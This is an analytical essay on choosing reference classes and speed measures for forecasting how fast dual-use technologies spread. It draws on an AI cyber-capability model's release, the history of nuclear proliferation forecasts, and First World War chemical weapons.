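# Choosing reference classes when forecasting how fast dual-use technologies spread

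## What a reference class is, and how the speed of spread is measured

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. Nuclear fission is used in power plants and in bombs, and a program that finds software flaws is as useful to thieves as to the people who repair the flaws. Such a technology usually starts with one state or laboratory and then spreads to other states, groups, firms or individuals. Economists call this spread diffusion. Its speed determines how long everyone else has to prepare, so governments and laboratories try to forecast it, often by looking at how fast earlier technologies spread.

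In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. The organisations had that interval, which some writers on AI policy call an adaptation buffer, to find and fix flaws in their own software.

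The announcement gives a figure of 6 to 12 months and cites a long-term trend, but it lists no past cases. Anyone who wants to check whether the figure is reasonable has to supply the cases, and the answer will depend on which cases they choose and how they count them.

### Forecasting from past cases

The method comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information describes the case itself, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that this particularly harms planning. A builder who considers each part of a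 project separately sees that a strike, a late delivery and a month of bad weather are each unlikely, but misses the substantial chance that at least one of them will happen. Their remedy was to ask "how long do such projects usually last?"

The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the frequency or speed of an outcome within it is the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure in five steps. The forecaster picks a class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such intuitions usually predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

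corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. An editor with no predictive skill should forecast 4,000 for every manuscript. At a correlation of 0.4, the range for a single book is still 92% as wide as the range for the whole class, so modest expertise narrows the margin of error very little. Kahneman and Tversky added that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

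Governments took up the idea some 25 years later, for roads and railways. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduced it to three steps: identify a class of past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class for roads held 172 completed projects. Half of them had overrun their budgets by more than about 15%, and a fifth by more than 32%. A planner who wants no more than a 20% risk of overrun therefore adds 32% to the estimate, so a motorway estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. Engineers at Ove Arup made the first recorded use of these figures in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had put the capital cost at about £320 million. Using the rail figures, the engineers calculated that a budget of £357 million would have a 50% chance of being enough, and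 £400 million an 80% chance.

The direction of the likely error is harder to predict when the method moves from construction to the spread of technology. Planners who reason from the details of their own project are nearly always too optimistic. An analyst who reasons from the details of a dangerous technology might forecast spread that is too slow, by listing every obstacle an imitator faces and forgetting that the imitator needs only one way round them. The analyst might also forecast spread that is too fast, by assuming that anyone who can read the paper can do the work. The class average corrects both errors, but there is no standard uplift to apply.

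Forecasters of spread can also have fewer cases to work with. Flyvbjerg had 172 roads, and statistical tests to show that projects within a category carried similar risk, but there have been far fewer nuclear weapons programmes. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with almost no distributional information behind it. They suggested widening the class by changing the quantity measured, since percentage overruns are easier to compare across industries than development costs. A forecaster of spread could, for instance, express an imitator's delay as a multiple of the time the first holder needed, though that would only help if the multiple turned out steadier than the delay.

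### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes. In Kahneman and Tversky's book example, an editor could compare the new book with others by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type. The broadest class has the most data but mixes dissimilar books. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only three of them, and the new one may fall outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky relied on judgement rather than calculation in thinking that books on the same topic might be the best compromise here.

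Even in the British transport figures, the forecast can depend on where the boundary between classes is drawn. Flyvbjerg's table puts guided buses on wheels in the road category and guided buses on tracks in the rail category. For a 20% risk of overrun, the road uplift is 32% and the rail uplift is 57%, so a £100 million guided busway should have a budget of £132 million if the buses run on wheels and £157 million if they run on tracks. Tracks may really make a project that much riskier, but the table alone can't show whether they do.

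Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and have discussed it since at least Hans Reichenbach in 1949. Frequentists face it because they define a probability as a frequency within some class, so they need to know which class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued, against the usual view, that versions of the other main accounts of probability face it as well. These include the subjectivist account, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls the number a personal judgement therefore still has the problem, because the judgement has to rest on some evidence, and the relevance of that evidence depends on how the forecaster classifies the case.

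Mythos Preview shows how wide the choice of reference class can be. It is an AI model, so earlier AI models form one class. It finds and exploits software flaws, so earlier attack tools form another. It is also a strategic capability that its holder tried to keep from general use, as the first nuclear states did with the bomb, and a commercial product with competitors. All four descriptions are true, but the records for these classes show very different speeds of spread, and the dates alone don't show which speed applies to Mythos Preview.

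Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly does not help, because a class that matches the case in every respect contains only that case. More data can help, but rarely in forecasts of this kind. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that the problem shrinks for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as a lender or a hospital does, because statistical tools can then check the predictions against many overlapping groups. The paper does not claim to solve the problem for an individual case. A government that asks when a rival will have some weapon faces an individual case, with only a handful of loose precedents. It has to argue for a class from the causes that made earlier technologies quick or slow to copy, or else weight several classes.

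### Five choices behind any figure for speed

Even after a forecaster has chosen a reference class, there is no single measure of how fast the technology spread. Any figure depends on a start event, an end event, a denominator, a rule for unfinished cases, and a summary statistic.

A forecaster could start the clock at invention, first demonstration, first publication or first sale. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months ran from June 2026. The same forecast is about 8 to 14 months if counted from the April announcement, and longer still if counted from the day the model finished training. In computer security, the clock usually starts when someone discloses a flaw. Security Decision Science's *Survival Analysis* warns that days since disclosure don't measure exposure, because attackers may have quietly exploited the flaw for months before.

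The choice of end event makes a larger difference, and there are at least four candidates for dual-use technologies. Knowledge means that someone other than the original holder understands how the technology works. Possession means having the device, material, code or weights. Competent use means being able to make the technology work reliably for its purpose. Harmful use means that someone has done damage with it. These usually happen in that order, but a person can buy or download a tool without understanding it. The time between them varies greatly. A design may be available in libraries for decades before a second group builds it, while code can be used within a day of publication. Harmful use also requires a motive, which the other three do not, so a technology can spread widely without ever being used to do damage.

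Anthropic's forecast is about when companies will have the technology. A hospital worried about its computers needs to know when criminals will use it to do harm, and the forecast doesn't give that date. The date of competent use also depends on the standard for competence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the same freely downloadable model trailed the leaders by 4 months on short hacking tasks and by almost 7 months on a long simulated attack.

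When choosing which event to measure, a forecaster has to trade ease of dating against relevance. A state can hide possession, and outsiders usually have to infer competence, but an attack tends to have victims and a known date. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, the medical statisticians Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) advise choosing an end-point that nobody can misclassify, which is why cancer studies often count deaths from any cause, not only deaths from the cancer. A forecaster who follows this advice will often measure harmful use, which is the rarest of the four events and so provides few cases.

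The denominator is the set of all cases that could have shown the outcome, including those that never did. A story of Kahneman's, which Flyvbjerg retells, shows what happens when forecasters ignore it. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. That range covers only the teams that finished. When all the teams are counted, the median falls towards the top of the range, because half of all the teams is equal to five-sixths of those that finished. Kahneman's team carried on, took eight years, and produced a curriculum that hardly anyone used.

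The denominator for weapons is open to dispute in a way that the one for school curricula is not. It could include every state, every state with the industry to build the weapon, or only those that tried. Counting states that never wanted the bomb helps in forecasting how many states will have one, but their not having it is poor evidence that it is hard to build.

Cases that have not finished need their own rule, because they can cause two similar problems with different consequences. Censoring means that a case is in the data but its outcome had not happened when observation stopped, so the analyst knows the case exists and how long it has gone without the outcome. Right truncation means that a case enters the data only if its outcome has already happened, so slow recent cases are missing altogether. Epidemiologists have to deal with both problems whenever a new disease appears, and *Best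 practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) lists them among the three main biases in estimating these delays.

*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates truncation with records of people who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. The records could include a patient whose symptoms began on 20 March only if the patient died within about 16 days, and one who fell ill on 31 March only if the patient died within about 5 days. The later patients therefore seem to die faster, even if the disease has not changed. Statistical methods can correct for this, but only for illnesses no longer than the whole period of observation. The records alone cannot be used to estimate the share of patients whose illness lasts longer than that. A list of technologies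 that amateurs have copied has the same defect. It can include an invention from 1980 that took forty years to copy, but it can include one from 2020 only if somebody copied it quickly. This is a serious problem for a young field such as laboratory biotechnology.

The last choice is whether to summarise the cases by their mean, their median, or the share that had spread by some date. Clark and colleagues note that analysts seldom use the mean, because times to an event tend to have a long tail of slow cases that pulls it upwards. For planning, the share is often the most useful, because a defender who prepares for the median date will be late half the time. Flyvbjerg's planners faced a similar decision when they chose between a 50% and a 20% chance of overrun. The equivalent here is to plan for the date by which a tenth or a fifth of past cases had already spread.

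### Ten possible adopters

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Ten states could adopt a technology. Four adopt it, after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years. The other six have not done so by year 10, when observation stops.

The average delay among the adopters is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5 years, so someone who reads only about them will report that the technology takes five years to spread. Yet at year 5 only two of the ten had it. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard tool for censored data, here tracks the share that has not yet adopted. That share falls with each adoption, from 100% to 90% at year 2, 80% at year 4, 70% at year 6 and 60% at year 8, where it stays. The median is the time at which the share reaches 50%. It had not done so by year 10, so the median for all ten exceeds 10 years.

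The mean for all ten states is at least 8 years. If the six remaining states all adopted the moment observation stopped, the total would be 20 + 60 = 80 years, and any later adoption would raise it. A more exact estimate requires an assumption. Four adoptions in 80 state-years of waiting is a rate of 5% a year. If that rate were constant and the same for every state, the median would be about 14 years.

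That assumption might easily be wrong. Clark and colleagues stress that standard methods work only if censoring is uninformative, meaning that the cases that drop out of view were as likely as the rest to have the event later. Here, the six holdouts may differ from the four adopters, for example because they signed a treaty or have no use for the technology. The same four adoption dates give different results depending on how the forecaster treats the holdouts. If the holdouts will never adopt, the spread has already ended at 40%. If two of them were never real candidates, the denominator falls to eight and the median becomes 8 years. If the forecaster removes all six, the median is 4 years.

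The length of observation also affects the measured speed. An analyst who looked in year 5 and counted only adopters would have found delays of 2 and 4 years, an average of 3. The technology would then seem to be spreading almost twice as fast as an older one with an identical history and a full ten years of records.

### The logistic curve

With more adopters than ten, researchers usually plot the share that has adopted against time, and the result is often shaped like an S. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest, and in 1961 Edwin Mansfield did the same for twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the standard form, the logistic curve. In slightly simpler notation:

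Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y(t) is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time t, so the formula assumes a fixed number of potential adopters. K is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The slope b measures how quickly adoption rises once it is under way, and a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when the share reaches half the ceiling, at time −a/b.

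The ceiling is the share of potential users who eventually adopt a technology, and the slope, b, measures how quickly adoption approaches that ceiling. People often use "fast" for both. The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is about 4.4 divided by b, whatever the ceiling is. If b is 0.5 a year, this takes roughly nine years, whether the technology eventually reaches all of its potential users or only a fifth of them.

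Economists have offered two broad explanations for the S shape. The first is that adopters differ, so large or skilled firms find the technology worthwhile early and others follow later. The second is that contact between adopters spreads information and reduces uncertainty, so each new user makes the next more likely. The difference matters when choosing a past technology as a guide to a new one, because similar curves can have different causes. The spread of a secret weapon may follow a similar curve to that of a kitchen appliance, but a curve fitted to the appliance would be of little help in predicting how secrecy affects the weapon's spread.

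The curve also has a known weakness, which is that it shows whether a country or firm has adopted a technology but not how much it then uses it. Fink and colleagues report earlier work showing that a country's path usually no longer looks logistic when the measure includes intensity of use.

Early data reveal little about the ceiling, which is a harder problem for forecasting. Suppose two technologies each start at 1% of potential adopters with a slope of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 20% and the other a ceiling of 90%. After two years they stand at 2.5% and 2.7%, a gap too small to detect in real data on a handful of states. After four years they are at 5.6% and 6.9%, and by year 10 they have reached 18% and 56%. A forecaster in year 2 therefore can't get the ceiling from the curve and in practice has to estimate it from earlier technologies.

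## Nuclear weapons

In 1960 four states had nuclear weapons, and anyone forecasting how many eventually would had only those few cases to go on. Many people made forecasts with dates and numbers, which can be checked against later events. Scholars have also listed failed attempts to get the bomb along with successes, an advantage over most histories of technology. By nearly every count, the spread of nuclear weapons has slowed.

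### Ten arrivals

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Nine still have them, because South Africa dismantled its six in the 1990s. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up arsenals, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union, so the list below leaves them out.

| State | First weapon or test | Years since the previous arrival |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
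| United Kingdom | 1952 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 4 |
| Israel | about 1967, no acknowledged test | 3 |
| India | 1974 | 7 |
| South Africa | about 1980, no test | 6 |
| Pakistan | about 1987, first test in 1998 | 7 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 19 |

The first four gaps between new nuclear states average just under five years, and the next five average a little over eight. No new state has acquired nuclear weapons in the twenty years since North Korea's first test. At the 1964–2006 pace of five new states in 42 years, the chance of a gap that long would be about 9%. This suggests a further slowdown, though ten cases are too few to be sure.

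The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers and binds its other members not to build the bomb. Timothy McDonnell reviewed the five later nuclear states, which built their weapons outside the treaty, and found that they also tend to have smaller and less sophisticated arsenals than the recognised powers and have carried out fewer tests.

The gap between arrivals depends both on how many states are trying and on how long each one takes. Forecasters misjudged both.

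### What forecasters expected

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts by American intelligence agencies and independent experts and found that most predicted far more nuclear states than emerged. In 1958 the National Planning Association, an American research group, predicted "a rapid rise in the number of atomic powers" by the mid-1960s (quoted in a Cato Institute chapter on nuclear alarmism). In a more careful 1960 study, it used indices of technology and industry to conclude that 12 countries could each make a few plutonium weapons within five years. France and China had tested by 1965 and India tested in 1974, but the other nine never built a bomb. The study named 14 more states that lacked either the technical manpower or the money, and of those only South Africa later built one. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were in none of the study's groups.

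In a 1960 election debate, John F. Kennedy spoke of 10, 15 or 20 countries having a nuclear capacity by 1964. There were five. In February 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him in a memorandum that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade, and perhaps many more later as costs fell. The eight were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never did. In March 1963, Kennedy warned at a press conference of 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. By the end of that decade there were seven or eight.

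McNamara had also ranked the candidates by their motive to acquire nuclear weapons, a ranking Kennedy omitted when he gave his public figure. McNamara rated China's motive as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and the others' as low or unclear. A forecaster who picked the top three would have identified both states that acquired nuclear weapons within ten years, China and Israel, and been wrong only about Egypt.

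Forecasts of the number of nuclear states rose again after the Chinese and Indian tests. Leonard Beaton, a British analyst who had been fairly optimistic in 1962, published a book after China's test in which he predicted 32 nuclear states by 1995, when there were actually eight. In 1966 American intelligence thought that only India was in a position to build a bomb in the next several years. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA named ten other states with the potential and the incentive to build one, and two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, later did. Yusuf calculates that if every state that was ever a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

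Forecasts of when a particular state would first test a nuclear weapon were sometimes too late and sometimes too early. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1957 it predicted that China would first test after 1967, but China tested in 1964. A 1966 estimate expected India to test in 1967, but India did not test until 1974. American analysts underestimated how quickly two determined rivals would succeed, and overestimated how many other states would become as committed.

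Yusuf attributes much of the error in the numbers to forecasters who treated the ability to build a bomb as the wish to have one. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it physically could. His reference class included only the four states that had built the bomb, so the share that had built one was bound to be 100%. Canada had chosen not to build one, though Beaton himself, with John Maddox, estimated that it had been able to since 1957. According to the Cato Institute chapter, Canada was the better prototype. Yusuf also faults the forecasters' methods, or lack of them, because he found no explanation of the basis for the numbers in any public forecast except the National Planning Association's studies.

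A warning about proliferation can turn out wrong because it prompts governments to act. Yusuf thinks that earlier intelligence reports on how agreements could slow the spread may have influenced Kennedy's emphasis on arms control. But this doesn't excuse the 1960 forecast, which had already failed four years before states signed the NPT.

### Seventeen projects

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, looks only at states that tried to build the bomb. He counts a project as dedicated if top leaders clearly committed to producing a bomb, which excludes tentative research and diplomatic bluff. He finds 17 such projects.

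All seven projects launched before 1970, those of the first seven states in the table above, succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten launched since 1970, only those of South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Six others had ended without a bomb when Hymans wrote, and Iran's outcome was uncertain. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early ones succeeding would have been about 1 in 160. The evidence is a little weaker than this because Hymans knew the outcomes before he chose a dividing year.

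The averages of 7 and 17 years cover only the projects that succeeded, so it is fairer to compare successes per project-year, like the rate per state-year for the ten invented adopters. The early projects had 7 successes in 7 × 7 = 49 project-years, or 0.14 a year. The later ones had at most 3 / (3 × 17) = 3/51, or 0.06 a year, since the 51 years cover only the three successes. Iraq spent nearly a decade on its project in the 1980s, and Iran's had run for about 28 years by 2013. Adding those years lowers the rate to 3/89, or 0.034, and including the other five failures would lower it further.

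At a steady rate of 0.14 a year, a project has a 76% chance of succeeding within ten years, compared with 29% at 0.034. Real projects do not have a steady rate, since none produces a bomb in its first year, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing the two periods. A practical advantage of the method is that it can include projects that were cut short. Iraq's ended with the 1991 Gulf War, and people still argue about whether it would have succeeded, but its years count in the denominator either way.

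### How far the dates can move

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) lists five faults in statistical studies of nuclear proliferation. The first is that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and researchers seldom check whether other plausible dates would change their results.

Possible dates for when Israel became a nuclear power range from 1960 to 1979. The usual date is 1967, but *Forecasting nuclear proliferation*, a Wikiversity article, uses September 1979, the date of a suspected test known as the Vela incident. It also mentions reports that France and Israel worked so closely together that the French test of 1960 in effect created two nuclear powers. India's date is also ambiguous, because it called its 1974 explosion peaceful and did not declare itself a nuclear-weapon state until 1998.

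Dating Israel to 1979 and India to 1998 raises the average for the early projects from 7 years to about 12. Dating Pakistan to its 1998 test raises the average for the later successes from 17 years to about 20. With these dates, the later successes took about 1.7 times as long as the early projects, compared with 2.4 times using Hymans's dates.

Failed projects are harder to date, and some are easy to leave out. In Yugoslavia, Tito backed a suspicious nuclear programme from the late 1940s and later explicitly ordered a bomb. In Egypt, Nasser started a weapons programme in the 1960s but gave it little money, partly because its head was an ally of his chief rival. If both counted as early failures, the early success rate would fall from seven out of seven to seven out of nine, still far above the later rate of three out of ten. Hymans reports that the pattern also holds under other ways of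 coding the cases.

Montgomery and Sagan also object that researchers use poor proxies for concepts such as the strength of the non-proliferation regime, and overlook prestige and bureaucratic power. Hymans does look inside bureaucracies, but he has to judge how well each state runs its institutions, and it is hard to do that without being swayed by how the project turned out. Montgomery and Sagan criticise researchers, too, for choosing data for convenience. Hymans drew his list of 17 from a working draft by Philipp Bleek, and Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counts 16, so the list is open to revision.

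The remaining two criticisms are that some findings repeat what everyone already believed and that others obscure data policymakers need. The first does not apply to the slowdown, since most forecasters had expected the opposite. The second is a fair warning about any average. North Korea is only one of ten later projects, but it was the one other governments most needed to forecast correctly, and the average would have misled them.

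### Why later projects did worse

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the book behind the essay, Hymans accepts that the bomb is technically easier to build than it used to be. He attributes the slowdown to management. A weapons project needs thousands of scientists and engineers who can make decisions on technical grounds, and states with strong, rule-bound bureaucracies tend to give them that freedom. In states that depend on one leader's personal rule, which Hymans calls neopatrimonial, the leader interferes, promotes flatterers and sets impossible deadlines. The more he wants the bomb, the more he interferes. States with strong bureaucracies ran most of the early projects, and neopatrimonial states ran most of the later ones.

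Money does not explain why some states built the bomb and others failed. Those that succeeded had an average income per head of $3,773 when they started, in 1990 dollars, against $5,520 for those that failed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none highly enriched. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge enrichment plant in 1997, along with blueprints for a bomb, from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. After Libya gave up its program in 2003, inspectors collecting the equipment found much of it still in its packing crates, so Libya had possession, in the sense used earlier, but not competent use.

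China does not fit this account well, because Mao's personal rule was as intrusive as any, yet the project took only nine years. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected his experts. Hymans adds that a merely competent manager would have met the original target of 1967, by which time the Cultural Revolution would probably have wrecked the work. He may well be right, but his theory is hard to refute if it can explain exceptions by crediting an unusually good manager.

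In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Scott Sagan calls the approach promising but raises two other difficult cases. North Korea fits Hymans's description of a badly run state, yet it made its own fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs) while under international sanctions. Iraq had the corruption and fear that Hymans describes, but inspectors found after the 1991 war that it was closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated. Hymans disputes how close Iraq was.

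The NPT is the obvious rival explanation, especially since it came into force in 1970, the year that divides the fast projects from the slow ones. Hymans replies that its inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, two decades after the slowdown began. Inspectors did not know of Iraq's huge project until the Gulf War exposed it. An essay on the history site Bunk likewise describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier". But even a weak treaty could slow a project that inspectors never detect, because a government that has promised not to build a bomb has to hide the work, which makes it harder to hire people and buy parts.

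Sagan gives more weight to export controls. These have tightened over time, so a state that started a weapons program in 1980 faced obstacles that one starting in 1950 did not. Libya's crates of unused equipment show that having it is not enough, but a better-run state might have used it well, so withholding it may still make a difference.

West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and Yusuf reports that forecasters widely believed such promises kept allies from starting their own nuclear programmes. The great powers making these promises could also threaten punishment. Security guarantees can explain why so few rich states tried to build nuclear weapons, but they do little to explain why Iraq's engineers failed.

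Later nuclear weapons projects took longer on average than early ones, and much of the slowdown may come from a change in which states were still trying. The states best able to build a bomb either built one early or settled for an ally's protection, so later projects came mostly from states with weaker institutions and fewer allies. The average time to a bomb could then rise even if no individual state found the job harder than before. The later record would therefore be a poor guide to how long a state like Japan would need. Japan belongs in a class with Britain and France, which had the bomb within the early average of about seven years, and it would probably start with far more knowledge and equipment than they had. However, tighter controls on nuclear technology would slow it down.

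### How quickly a state could build one

Governments often want to know how long a state would take to build a nuclear bomb if it decided to do so now. Specialists call this nuclear latency, and Sagan argues that most attempts to measure it have misled people.

One common approach counts the states capable of building nuclear weapons. In 1984 Stephen Meyer published a list based on indicators such as steel production and electrical capacity. He used substitutes for skills he could not measure, assuming, for example, that a country that manufactured cars had enough specialists in explosives and electronics. He counted 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll later extended the list, assumed that any state could buy uranium on the world market, and counted 48 for 1992.

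North Korea was not among the 48, although it had already removed plutonium-bearing fuel from its reactor. A 2007 data set by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago's latent capability in 2001 above that of North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. Sagan argues that these lists measure general industry and neglect the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, without which no state can make its own bomb. He also points out that they measure self-sufficiency, which no nuclear state has ever had, since even the first two had help from foreign scientists or spies.

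Engineers have tried to improve forecasts by adding up the time needed for each step of building a bomb. In 1977 a team under Albert Wohlstetter estimated that nine states with access to fissile material could build a bomb within a year, and that fifteen others with reactors could build one in four years. Of the nine, only South Africa went on to build one. Pakistan, one of the fifteen, took about ten years, using a different technical route from the one the team had assumed. In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues broke a uranium weapons project into 196 tasks and calculated that a state starting with refined ore could have six bombs in about six and a half years, or in five years if it rushed.

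The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, examined the historical record. Of 18 countries that took an interest in centrifuge enrichment, seven reached production, after 14 years on average. For plutonium extraction, 13 of 19 did so, after an average of ten years. These averages cover only the material for a bomb, yet both are longer than Harney's estimate for the entire project. The engineers' estimates seem to allow time for each task but not for things going wrong.

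Sagan also distrusts the historical averages, because they mix advanced industrial states with poor ones and early buyers with those that faced later export controls. He concludes that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera". For planning, the engineering figure better approximates how fast a competent state could build a weapon, while the historical average better approximates how long states have usually taken.

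### Four denominators

The share of countries that acquired nuclear weapons depends on which countries are included in the denominator. Bleek finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 16 launched one, and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver.

| Denominator | Number of states | Share that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| All members of the United Nations today | 193 | 5% |
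| Technically capable states, on Stoll's count for 1992 | 48 | at most 19% |
| States that explored a weapon | 31 | 32% |
| States that launched a programme | 16 | 63% |

The second row is marked "at most" because Stoll's 48 countries exclude North Korea, so they can include no more than nine of the ten builders. The last row combines older and newer projects, but Hymans found that the rate fell from 100% for projects launched before 1970 to 30% for those launched since.

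Leaving aside the disputed count of capable states, about 16% of states explored a weapon, 52% of those launched a programme, and 63% of those succeeded. Multiplying these rates gives the 5% in the first row. The biggest drop is at the first stage, since more than four-fifths of states never explored a weapon. Healey and many of his contemporaries took the success rate of states that had committed themselves to a bomb and applied it to every state that could have built one. With some 20 capable states, that produces a forecast much like Kennedy's.

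The right reference class depends on what the forecaster knows about the state. If the forecaster knows only that it has reactors and engineers, the base rate of acquiring a bomb is below a fifth. If its scientists have been studying weapons, the rate is about a third. Once its leader has ordered a bomb, the overall rate is 63%, but the 30% rate for later projects is probably a better guide for a state with weak institutions. None of these rates covers a fixed period, so to estimate timing the forecaster needs the rate per project-year, which is about 3% to 6% for the later projects.

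### Iran and the count in 2026

Iran's is the only project in Hymans's list that was still under way when he wrote. He dated its start to the mid-1980s and cited an Israeli estimate that the first bomb could come in 2015 or 2016 at the earliest. Iran built no bomb in either year. Murphy (2026) reports in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% by June 2025. Weapons grade is about 90%, and the stock would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency also said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

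That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. By October 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for seven months. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the agency did not know exactly where another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, was or whether it held nuclear material. Within a week the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

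The later rate is well below the early rate of 0.14 a year whether or not Iran is included. Counting Iran as an active project from 1985 to 2026 gives three successes in about 102 project-years, or 0.03 a year. Excluding it, on the grounds that the IAEA saw no coordinated programme, gives three in 61, or 0.05 a year.

Neither rate is a good forecast for Iran, which may still have most of the material it needs. Enriching from 60% to 90% is a short step, and the average project in the class had not come so close. Hymans warned in 2013 that an attack could speed up Iran's project. He thought the reluctance of its best scientists had been holding it back and that bombing would rally them. The war is now a test of that prediction, but nobody outside Iran can easily see the result because inspectors are shut out.

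At the end of 2026, there are still nine known nuclear states. This count reflects only what outsiders have been able to establish, which can take years. Israel probably had a weapon by 1967, but its arsenal was not publicly revealed until 1986.

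## Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons do harm through toxicity rather than blast. Armies first used them on a large scale in the First World War. In the 1930s, German research on insecticides led to nerve agents, which are far more lethal. A Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, attacked civilians with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995. The time chemical weapons took to spread ranges from a month to 58 years, depending on who was copying and which two events mark the start and end.

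| Start event | End event | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| French phosgene shells, February 1916 | German shells with a similar gas, March 1916 | about a month |
| German chlorine attack at Ypres, April 1915 | British chlorine attack at Loos, September 1915 | 5 months |
| German gas attack on the Russian front, May 1915 | Russian attack in kind | over a year |
| A state starts a programme (ten cases since 1955) | It has a stockpile | median 5.5 years, range 1 to 28 |
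| Discovery of the first nerve agent, 1936 | Iraq's use of one in battle, 1984 | 48 years |
| Discovery of the first nerve agent, 1936 | Aum's first lethal attack with one, 1994 | 58 years |

### The race of 1915

On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium. The British first used gas in reply at Loos on 25 September. The wind was almost still, and in three days their own gas caused 2,639 British casualties, seven of them fatal. The five-month gap therefore measures the time to first use, and competent use took longer.

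Britain could move this quickly because chlorine was already familiar. Towns disinfected their water with it, and dye makers used phosgene, a deadlier gas that both sides soon adopted. The response time is measured from Germany's demonstration that such chemicals could work as weapons, so it excludes the decades in which industry had learned to make them. Even so, Britain produced only about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and its army needed two months just to find a supplier. Russia had a weaker chemical industry and took more than a year to respond, and its second gas attack caused only Russian casualties.

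Every main belligerent in the First World War eventually followed Germany in using chemical weapons. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* lists France, Britain, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States. These were industrial states already at war, with a very strong motive to adopt the weapons, so their record shows how fast a weapon can spread when production is almost the only obstacle.

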